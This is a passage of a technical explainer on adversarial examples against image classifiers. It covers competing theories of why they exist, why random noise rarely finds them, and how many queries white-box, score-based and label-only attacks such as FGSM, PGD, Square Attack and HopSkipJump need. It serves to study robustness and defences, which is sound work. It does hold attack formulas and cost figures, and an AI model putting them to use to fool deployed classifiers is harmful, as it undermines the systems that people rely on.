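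Shamir and colleagues imagine pictures of cats and guacamole as points on a flat sheet inside a box. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet, in a "clinging" phase, and then presses shallow dents into the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than putting up vertical walls between them. The dents can stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. Training does not discourage such steep changes, because no training picture lies far off the sheet.

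An attacker then needs to move the image only a short distance off the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it is nearly at right angles to the direction that leads to real guacamole pictures. A random perturbation of length 1 in n dimensions has entries of about 1/√n, so it appears as a faint speckle without the color or texture of guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line within a plane and on a plane within three-dimensional space. The boundary moved close to the data in the first few passes through the training set and later bent around individual points. They also report supporting results on natural images.

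Shamir and colleagues also explain the relabelling experiment differently. Suppose the first network's boundary runs a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every guacamole up by 2ε, and a new network is trained on these images with the labels swapped. The lowered cats are now labelled guacamole, so the new boundary settles ε above them. That is ε below the original cats, almost the same place as the old boundary. The new network therefore recognises clean cats without having learned any fragile feature of cats. Shamir and colleagues say that this need not contradict the feature-based explanation.

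The dimpled-manifold account is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran's attacks. He pictures the gradient as having one part along the sheet, which carries features of the target class, and another part off the sheet, which is random and specific to one network. He tried to use only the random part, and the resulting examples did not fool other networks or teach new networks to classify ordinary images. If the dimpled-manifold account is right, moves off the sheet should work on many networks, because all their boundaries lie close to the same sheet. Nakkiran did not measure where the sheet lies, so his result does not settle whether the account is correct.

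Errors do not always require leaving the surface either. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on their two concentric spheres even when every point stayed on its own sphere. But a sphere in 500 dimensions is a surface of 499 dimensions, whereas the surface of natural pictures should have far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. The output of a layer is a list of numbers h, one for each unit. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature the network detects, such as fur or stripes, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists:

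h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. A layer with 20 units has at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. An active feature then produces small false readings of the others. The network can suppress these as long as few features are active at once, which is usual for real pictures.

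An attacker can activate many features together. If 50 features each overlap the "gibbon" direction by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.02, then each feature adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the false reading for gibbon, and together they add 0.1. Small effects accumulate here as they do in the linear account, and the overlaps determine which effects add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. Each model is trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When features rarely occur together, overlap between them causes little error, so the model stores more of them.

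Researchers trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time. They attacked each model with a perturbation one tenth as long as an average input. The attacks did more damage to models with more features per unit. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the models stored features in opposite pairs along the same line.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether changing robustness affects superposition. They adversarially trained new models, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. These models stored fewer features per unit than ordinary models at the same sparsity, and in the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one. In the toy models, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other.

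They could test only one of these directions in a real network, because they had no way to control superposition there. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at several strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time, which should be harder when many features overlap. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which suggests that robustness had reduced superposition.

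Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean pictures to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM, which takes a single step.

Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, and the ResNet18 result has another possible explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, the network has fewer features to store and will overlap them less. Lower superposition would then result from robustness rather than cause it. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their results are compatible with several causes and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

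### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

The toy models of Gorton and Lewis reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies classification directly. In its artificial task, each input contains some numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so the researchers can calculate the true class after any perturbation. The network must pass this evidence through fewer units than there are classes.

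For a network of this linear kind, they proved that the best perturbation δ of a given Euclidean norm for moving an input from class j towards class k satisfies

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attacker should change each number according to how far its direction overlaps the difference wₖ − wⱼ.

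An attack can also change the evidence for classes other than the original and the target. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that an attack from 1 to 2 pushes along (−1, 1). The attack doesn't change the evidence for a third class with the direction (1, 1)/√2, because the overlap is zero. But if the third class has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, and the attack sharply lowers the evidence for it.

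PGD found almost exactly the perturbations that the formula predicts. The cosine similarity between the found and predicted perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 units. Attacks also transferred between networks that had arranged their features alike, and the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more similar. When there were as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

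With two units, the share of inputs that withstood attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The task itself probably caused part of this drop, because the largest totals are closer together when there are more classes. Even with one unit per class, the share was lower for five classes (92.0%) than for two.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. In one example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". They compared such side effects with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 units and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. But the 2-unit networks classified only 58.7% of clean pictures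 correctly, compared with 89.3% for the 10-unit networks.

The correlation also rose without the narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, when stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. But this correlation measures which other classes an attack disturbs, not how small a perturbation can be and still succeed, so it cannot show that the networks with more overlap were easier to fool.

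Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition "suffices" for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. GoogLeNet computes its 1,000 class scores from 1,024 values, so the number of classes alone does not force their directions to overlap. Superposition could still occur in GoogLeNet, because a trained network may use far fewer dimensions than it has, and earlier layers may hold many more features than classes.

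### Which explanations can be true together?

All the explanations could apply to the same perturbation, because a faint pattern can predict the class, vary little from one real picture to the next, and share a direction inside the network with other features. Stevinson and colleagues also expect attacks on overlapping features to move pictures off the surface where natural pictures lie, as the dimpled-manifold account requires, because real pictures do not activate features in the combinations these attacks produce.

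Researchers disagree about whether fragility comes from the data or from the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a feature is fragile because of how it varies across photographs, so a wider network trained on the same photographs should still learn it. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Removing the overlaps from a full-sized network without changing its training photographs would test the two predictions against each other, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for removing them.

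If the main cause is overfitting that tilts the decision boundary without improving accuracy, then correct labels, more data or stopping training earlier should make deep networks much harder to fool. But if the fragile patterns help predict the class, more photographs will only train the network to use them better. The dimpled-manifold account requires the shortest path across an ordinary network's decision boundary to run nearly perpendicular to the surface on which natural images lie.

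None of these explanations is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that the field had no consensus on the basic mechanism, and Stevinson and colleagues expect the answer to vary with the attack and the model.

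## Why does random noise almost never do the same?

Random noise almost never turns a panda into a gibbon because its effects on the score largely cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. The slope of 0.0107 assumed earlier for every pixel value shows how much this matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 150,528 values goes up or down by 0.007. Each change then moves the logit gap between "gibbon" and "panda" up or down by 0.000075. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of

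0.0107 × 0.007 × √150,528 ≈ 0.029

The chosen signs moved the gap by 11.27, which is √150,528, or about 388, times the standard deviation of the shift from random noise. To close panda's assumed lead of 6.36, random noise would have to produce a shift 219 standard deviations above its average. For one standard deviation to match the lead, the noise would have to change each value by about 1.5, more than the whole range from black to white on a scale from 0 to 1.

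Random noise does not undo the attack either. The altered panda had a gap of 4.91, which is 169 standard deviations above zero. A coin-toss pattern of the same strength would therefore leave the label at "gibbon".

If w is the list of slopes, the attacker's chosen signs gain ε‖w‖₁, while random signs produce a change with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. The ratio of the two reaches its maximum, √n, only when all n slopes have the same size. If the slopes followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 310 for a picture of this size.

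Put geometrically, a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. In n dimensions, a random step therefore moves only about 1/√n of its length in the direction that most raises confidence in the wrong class.

### How much longer must the noise be?

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary is flat, the distance to it in a random direction is typically about √n times the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label, where n is the number of input values. *DeepFool* estimated that shortest perturbation for GoogLeNet at 0.19% of an image's Euclidean norm on average. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so random noise would need a norm about 74% as large as the image's to reach a flat boundary at that distance.

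The factor varies by direction. The distance to a flat boundary is more than 1.5√n times the shortest distance in half of all random directions, and less than 0.5√n times the shortest distance in about one in twenty.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports a test of an ImageNet network on a panda photograph with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel value, which gives a typical Euclidean length of about 31. The network labeled the noisy image "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. A targeted attack caused a misclassification with a perturbation only 0.189 long, and an untargeted attack produced the label "indri", a kind of lemur, with a perturbation of 0.024.

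For curved boundaries, the √n rule of Fawzi and colleagues holds only if the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at the point where it bends most sharply. For one random direction and 150,528 inputs, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be more than 750,000 times the distance from the picture to the boundary.

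The condition is so strict because random noise has to move the picture a long way to reach the boundary, and the boundary can bend towards the shifted picture over that whole distance. Suppose the boundary is a distance r from the original picture and curves around it with radius R. Noise of length L at right angles to the shortest path then brings the picture closer to the boundary by about L²/(2R). If L is √n·r, this effect alone covers the distance r once R falls to n·r/2. For the panda picture, that radius is about 75,000 times r, so the boundary would look flat close up.

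Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who draws m random directions and looks for the best mixture of them. One random direction contains about 1/n of the squared length of the ideal direction, so m of them contain about m/n. The best mixture therefore has to be √(n/m) times as long as the shortest perturbation. For the panda picture, using 1,505 directions (1% of n) reduces this factor from 388 for a single direction to 10. A perturbation ten times as long as GoogLeNet's average shortest perturbation is about 2% of the picture's norm. Attackers who cannot compute slopes can search such mixtures by querying the model.

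They tested the rule by attacking four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each network and as few as one hundredth of the directions. The average length was within 10% of the prediction in every case. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, it was 4% above the prediction when the attack used one hundredth of the directions. They did not test a single random direction, where the theorem is most sensitive to curvature.

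Another demonstration allowed only changes made by mixing the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random positions and sizes. These mixtures covered one in 228 of the dimensions. The search still found an invisible pattern of words that made the network classify the image as "pineapple". Words are not random directions, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the example shows that an attacker can succeed with only a small fraction of the dimensions.

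Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where boundaries between different pairs of classes met. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), describes a similar pattern in the loss, which curves strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. The network therefore behaves like a linear classifier in most random directions, and noise has to be very strong to fool it.

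### The odds of a lucky draw

A tester might hope to make up for the cancellation by drawing noise many times. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated the odds. Suppose a flat boundary lies at Euclidean distance ε from a picture with n pixel values, and the tester draws noise evenly from a ball of radius δ, at least as large as ε. The probability that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

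½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

With noise up to ten times as long as the shortest attack, ε²/δ² is 0.01. In three dimensions the bound is 49%, so at least one of a handful of draws would probably cross the boundary. The bound falls to about one in ten million with 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, and to less than one in 10³²⁸ with 150,528 inputs.

Sutton and colleagues then built a problem in which a classifier is accurate and resists random noise but is still vulnerable to an attacker. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap, but in many dimensions almost no points fall in the overlap. With ε = 0.05, 150,528 dimensions and evenly spread points, their theorems give an error rate below one in 10⁸⁰. An attacker can move almost any point across the boundary with a change of length 0.1. Random noise drawn from a ball of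 radius 2.5, 25 times that length, moves a point across the boundary at most about twice in ten million draws.

Noise misses the boundary in this model because a small gap separates the boundary from typical points. In a variant, Sutton and colleagues cut one ball in half, made each half a class and moved the halves apart. With any fixed gap between the halves, the chance that random noise causes an error shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, but with no gap it stays above a fixed level. This is because, without the gap, typical points lie within about 1/√n of the boundary, and random noise moves them about that far in its direction. A small margin around the data can therefore keep random tests from revealing a weakness that an attack can still exploit.

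### What 2,000 draws did to real pictures

Sutton and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. For CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used 20,480 pictures and two ready-made networks. They shifted each correctly classified picture along its input gradient, by a Euclidean length of up to 5, and recorded the smallest length that changed the label. For each picture whose label changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to two, five or ten times as long as the attack.

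The table gives results for test pictures, with medians over the class pairs for the first three collections. The last three columns give the share of attackable pictures that the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 draws.

| Pictures | Inputs | Attackable | Noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
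| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

These shares overstate how often a single draw succeeds. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack of length 1.94 made a network mistake a cat for an aeroplane. Noise ten times as long, which changed some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white, fooled the network in only 83 of 2,000 draws, and in only four draws for a picture of an aeroplane.

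### Why did noise succeed more often than the theory predicts?

For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that random noise ten times as long as the attack should succeed at most about once in ten million draws. Over 2,000 draws, noise should therefore fool the network on at most about 2 in 10,000 pictures, but it fooled the network on about 41%. This rate varied between class pairs, from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. The formula is sound, so at least one of its assumptions must fail. Either the attacks were longer than necessary, the boundaries were not flat, or both.

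For some pictures, the recorded attacks were certainly longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues computed the slopes once, at the original picture, and then moved in the resulting direction in steps of about 0.02, so the recorded lengths are only upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. Random noise at most as long as the attack also fooled the network on a few pictures, including 0.26% of the attackable test pictures of birds and cats. That could not happen if every recorded attack were the shortest possible, whatever the shape of the boundary.

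Attacks modestly longer than the true distance to the boundary would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 result. If the true distance were 60% of the recorded length and the boundary were flat, each picture would have a slightly better than even chance of being misclassified at least once in 2,000 noise draws. For the cat, the 83 successful draws imply a flat boundary about 0.61 away, which would make the attack about three times as long as necessary.

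Curvature could also contribute. If the boundary curves around a picture with a radius less than about 50 times its distance from the picture, almost every random draw ten times as long as that distance will cross it. But the boundary has to curve that way in most directions, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report strong curvature in only a few. Attacks that were too long therefore seem more likely to be the main cause. Running a stronger attack, such as DeepFool, on the same pictures would help to separate the two causes.

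The ImageNet figures are even further from the bound, which is effectively zero. Noise caused 2.5% of the pictures to be misclassified. If the boundary were flat, the recorded attacks on those pictures would have to be roughly eleven times longer than necessary, which is possible for pictures almost on the boundary because the search used fixed steps. The theory therefore does not reliably predict exact rates. It does correctly predict that noise of a given relative length is far less likely to cause a misclassification on ImageNet than on the smaller pictures, although the networks also differed.

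### Passing a noise test

Testing ResNet50 with random noise of five times the norm of the known attacks would have revealed almost no weakness, although a single gradient direction was enough to fool it on 94.2% of the pictures. A model can therefore pass every practical random-noise test and still be vulnerable to attack.

Noise tests tell more when the noise is strong enough to cause some errors. For a flat boundary, the distance follows from the error rate μ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

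distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the bound for the two spheres, so an error rate of 1% again puts the boundary 2.33σ away. For the panda that became a "miniature poodle", the formula predicts a distance of 0.246, and the targeted attack found an error at 0.189.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports a similar match for most test pictures on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In practice, the method can show that a boundary is near but not that one is far away. Even with σ = 0.6, a distance above 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, which would take too many draws to confirm.

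The researchers also used noise to check published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing. Other work had already shown that these defences only made the slopes useless to an attacker and left the errors in place. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed the problem early. However, poor accuracy under noise does not always mean that a defence has failed. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but was less accurate under Gaussian noise (78.2%, compared with 96.9%).

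Some researchers want to measure resistance to random disturbances for its own sake. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define probabilistic robustness as the chance that a model still gives the right answer after a random perturbation. They consider it more relevant to hospitals than robustness to the worst-case perturbation. On pictures of bowel tissue, a ResNet-18 was right 90.68% of the time, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was 40.20%. Blur changes neighbouring pixels together, so its effects need not cancel like those of independent noise. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a way to estimate how large a network's error may become under a given amount of noise, without access to the network's parameters.

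Such measures suit accidental disturbances but cannot replace a test against attackers, because resisting most perturbations can be much easier than resisting all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some problems, probabilistic robustness requires no more training examples than ordinary learning, with almost no loss of accuracy. Worst-case robustness can require an arbitrarily large number of examples.

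### Training on noise

If random noise rarely points in the weak direction, training on noisy pictures should do little to remove the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training two maxout networks on noisy MNIST digits. For the first, they randomly added ε to or subtracted it from each pixel value. For the second, they added a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value. On digits altered with FGSM, the first network got 86.2% wrong and the second 90.4%, both with average confidence above 97%. The network trained without noise had got 89.4% wrong, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%.

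Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the failure to the same cancellation. The average of w·η over random noise is zero, so a noisy picture is often no harder to classify than the original, and sometimes easier. Adversarial training instead uses the few perturbations that raise the loss.

Training with much stronger noise also failed to protect networks in experiments by Sutton and colleagues. They retrained nine of their two-class CIFAR-10 networks with random changes of up to 1 per pixel value, the whole range from black to white. Average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of correctly classified pictures that they could successfully attack stayed at about 90%. Successful attacks needed larger changes for some class pairs. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the less accurate networks misclassified the pictures nearest the boundary before any attack, which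 removed those pictures from the test.

Sutton and colleagues also criticise defences that use random noise after training, because finding even one harmful perturbation can take exponentially many draws. One such defence is randomized smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a smoothed classifier that returns the class a base network predicts most often across copies of the picture with added Gaussian noise. If that class gets more than half the votes, no perturbation below a certain Euclidean length can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The criticism is strong against using noise to search for attacks on the base network, but weaker against smoothing. Smoothing only has to estimate how often the most common answer occurs, and its guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the base network.

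Noise training has worked better in other studies. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that it moderately improved resistance to attack, though less than adversarial training did. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when attacks were restricted to the surface containing the real pictures, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true border between the classes, where people also found the pictures difficult.

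The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. By the formula for a flat boundary, a 22.5% error rate under noise means that many pictures have errors very close to them. Training on noise moves the boundary away only to the extent that the network learns to handle noise on pictures it has never seen.

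## What must an attacker learn from the model, and at what cost?

An attacker who has a picture and has chosen the size of the change needs to learn only its direction, which for the panda means whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 pixel values. An attacker who has the network's parameters can find the whole direction with one calculation. Otherwise, the attacker has to infer it by querying the model, sending one input per query and reading the output. Published attacks need from about a hundred to many thousands of queries per picture, depending mainly on whether the model returns scores or only a label.

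The attacker can get some signs wrong and still succeed. If all the slopes have the same size and a fraction q of the signs are right, the step has 2q − 1 of its full effect, because the wrong signs cancel part of the effect of the right ones. In the worked example, the full step raised the logit gap by 11.27 and panda's lead was 6.36. To overcome that lead, 2q − 1 must be at least 0.56, so the attacker must get about 78% of the signs right, compared with about 50% from random guessing.

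With a larger step, the attacker needs to get fewer of the signs right. Tests of query attacks often allow changes of 0.05. A change of that size on the same pixel scale would have a full effect of about 80 if the logits stayed linear that far, and getting 54% of the signs right would then be enough.

Learning every gradient sign would take many queries even under ideal conditions. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) considers an imaginary model that returns the exact number of wrong signs in each guess. To learn n signs, the attacker then needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries and at most n. The panda image has 150,528 signs, so the attacker needs between about 8,750 and 150,528 queries. The lower bound follows because learning all the signs requires 150,528 bits, and each response is one of n + 1 numbers, so it carries at most about 17 bits.

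### With the parameters: one backward pass, or twenty

The backward pass that gives FGSM all its slopes takes only a few times as long as classifying the picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the size of one step, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Without the projection, twenty steps of ε/4 could change a value by 5ε.

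Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the loss at a rate of 1 until the change reaches 0.3ε, where a ReLU switches and the rate becomes −1. FGSM raises the value by the full ε and leaves the loss 0.4ε lower than at the start. PGD with steps of ε/4 goes to 0.25ε and then to 0.5ε, where the negative slope sends it back to 0.25ε. It keeps alternating between these two points, where the loss is 0.25ε and 0.1ε higher than at the start, respectively.

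*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes how researchers came to see FGSM as a test that underestimates a network's weakness. PGD replaced it as the standard after Madry and colleagues reported in 2018 that runs from many random starting points ended at similarly high losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much better solution. In Durgule's own experiments on small pictures of clothing, the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. A thorough test with three restarts took 60 backward passes per picture.

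### With scores: estimating the slopes

An attacker who receives scores can measure a slope by raising one pixel value slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for one complete set of slopes. Twenty steps of PGD would take more than six million queries.

ZOO, an attack from 2017, used score differences of this kind in place of the true gradient. According to Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, it outperformed the earlier black-box attacks, which relied on substitute models, and prompted a long series of successors. Many of these save queries by changing all the pixel values at once. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate:

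ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

Here f is the score the attacker wants to change, such as the right class's lead, each uᵢ is a random direction, μ is a small distance and m is the number of directions. Each query measures the slope of f along one random direction, which mixes the slopes of all the pixels. Multiplying each measurement by its uᵢ and averaging the results makes a pixel's own slope add up over the queries, while the other pixels' contributions tend to cancel.

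The estimate is very noisy when m is much smaller than n, but it can still be good enough to fool the classifier. If all the slopes have the same size, the chance that an estimated slope has the right sign is about Φ(√(m/n)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Getting 54% of the signs right takes about 1,500 queries, and getting 78% right takes about 91,000. So an attacker could fool a linear model using a step of 0.05 with about a sixtieth of the queries needed for the panda's step of 0.007.

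Andrew Ilyas and other researchers used the random-direction estimate in an attack published in 2018. Their 2019 Bandit attack needed fewer queries on real pictures because it also used two regularities: neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, and slopes change little from one step to the next.

Random search needs no estimate of the slopes. The attacker tries a change, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the right class's lead has shrunk. Square Attack, published in 2020, does this with square blocks of pixels. Javeri and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. It fooled the network on 99.47% of the pictures, with an average of 134 queries per successful attack. Bandit fooled it on 87.05%, with an average of 252 queries per successful attack.

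Square Attack needed almost as many queries on CIFAR-10, 112 on average, although those pictures have only a forty-ninth as many inputs. This is probably largely because it changes whole blocks, so the attack doesn't need to find 150,528 separate signs. But the result does not carry over to the panda. A change of 0.05 is almost 13 of the 255 grey levels, while the panda's was one or two, and a smaller step requires a more accurate direction.

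*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides the broadest comparison of query attacks, with tests on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The collection has since grown to 29 query attacks. Square Attack was the best score-based method that used random search. The strongest score-based attack overall, MCG, combined queries with a surrogate model, a model the attacker controls. Some pictures required many queries for every attack, and these tended to lie far from a decision boundary. Two newer network designs, ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, generally required more queries than ResNet-50.

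Zheng and colleagues also compared the paths of PGD and NES, an attack that estimates slopes from scores. NES is less efficient and fails more often, which they attribute to its following only an approximate direction.

Newer methods are designed to get more information from each query. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, keep a probability distribution over the unknown slopes and narrow it with each query. Earlier methods of this type moved in the direction most likely to improve the score, even if the improvement was tiny. In one of their examples, two directions each have a 97.7% chance of helping, but the expected gain is 2.05 for one and 0.21 for the other. GRAPE chooses the direction with the highest expected gain, and was on average 5.4 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

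### With labels only: following the boundary

Some models return only a class label. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a theoretical study of attacks on language models, proves that the minimum number of queries needed for an attack is inversely proportional to the information in each answer. A label from a set of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits. Near an ordinary panda photograph, it carries almost none, because the model returns "panda" after nearly every small change.

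The label becomes informative at a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change it. Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, therefore starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original picture while keeping the label wrong. The intermediate pictures may look nothing like the original, but the attacker aims to end with one that resembles it.

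HopSkipJump, a later method, also estimates which way the boundary faces. As Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) explain in *Rewriting the Budget*, about half of the small random shifts from a boundary point give the wrong class and half the right one. The attacker averages the random directions, counting each as +1 if it gives the wrong class and −1 if it gives the right one:

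direction ≈ (1/m) · Σ φᵢuᵢ

Here φᵢ is the +1 or −1, so this is the earlier estimate with each measured slope replaced by its sign. On a flat boundary, the attacker needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many queries to find an equally accurate direction. Much of the extra querying comes from reaching the boundary and returning to it after every move. A binary search halves the remaining interval with each query, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting interval.

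Salmani and colleagues report that Boundary Attack originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find a minimal perturbation reliably on large datasets such as ImageNet. Later methods cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

An attack is much harder when the attacker aims for a specific wrong class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, found that the main obstacle is reaching that target class. They tested directions given by the signs of the differences between the original picture and another picture. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions led to the target class when the other picture came from that class, but only 0.5% did when it came from an unrelated class. An attacker who knows what the target class looks like therefore needs fewer queries.

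With one picture of the target class and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump. With 30 pictures of the target class, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, or 51 grey levels, so the results are weak evidence about invisible changes. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of pictures and HopSkipJump on 51.8%.

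| What the attacker receives | Goal | Change per pixel value | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Any wrong class | 0.007 for the panda | One backward pass with FGSM, 20 in a typical PGD run |
| Scores | Any wrong class | Up to 0.05 | 134 queries on average, 99.47% success |
| Labels | A chosen class | Up to 0.2 | 40.2% success within 5,000 queries |

The rows differ in the network, the goal and the permitted change, so they show the rough scale of what each attack requires rather than exact ratios. In a fair comparison at the panda's step size, both kinds of query attack would probably need more queries.

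### Is there a minimum number of queries?

Published query counts only show what existing attacks need, and a better attack might need fewer. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for a minimum number of queries that applies to every attack. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct answers and the training method, but not the training examples or the random choices made during training. Each query returns one of two labels. To succeed, the attacker must cause at least half as many errors across the input distribution as an attacker who knew the classifier completely.

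The proof counts possible outcomes. There are at most 2^q different sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different plans, where a plan assigns a perturbation to every input. Let β be the largest share of possible trained classifiers on which any single plan succeeds. All the plans together then succeed on at most a share 2^q·β. To fail with a probability of at most κ, the attacker needs

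q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/β)

If the best single plan works on one classifier in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries for a 99% chance of success. The minimum depends on how much the boundaries a training method can produce vary, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as the entropy of the boundaries.

In one example, two classes of points lie on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each stretch of its boundary depends on the few examples nearby. The attacker therefore learns little about one stretch from another, and the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a single straight line, the attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches, and these determine the whole line regardless of the number of training examples.

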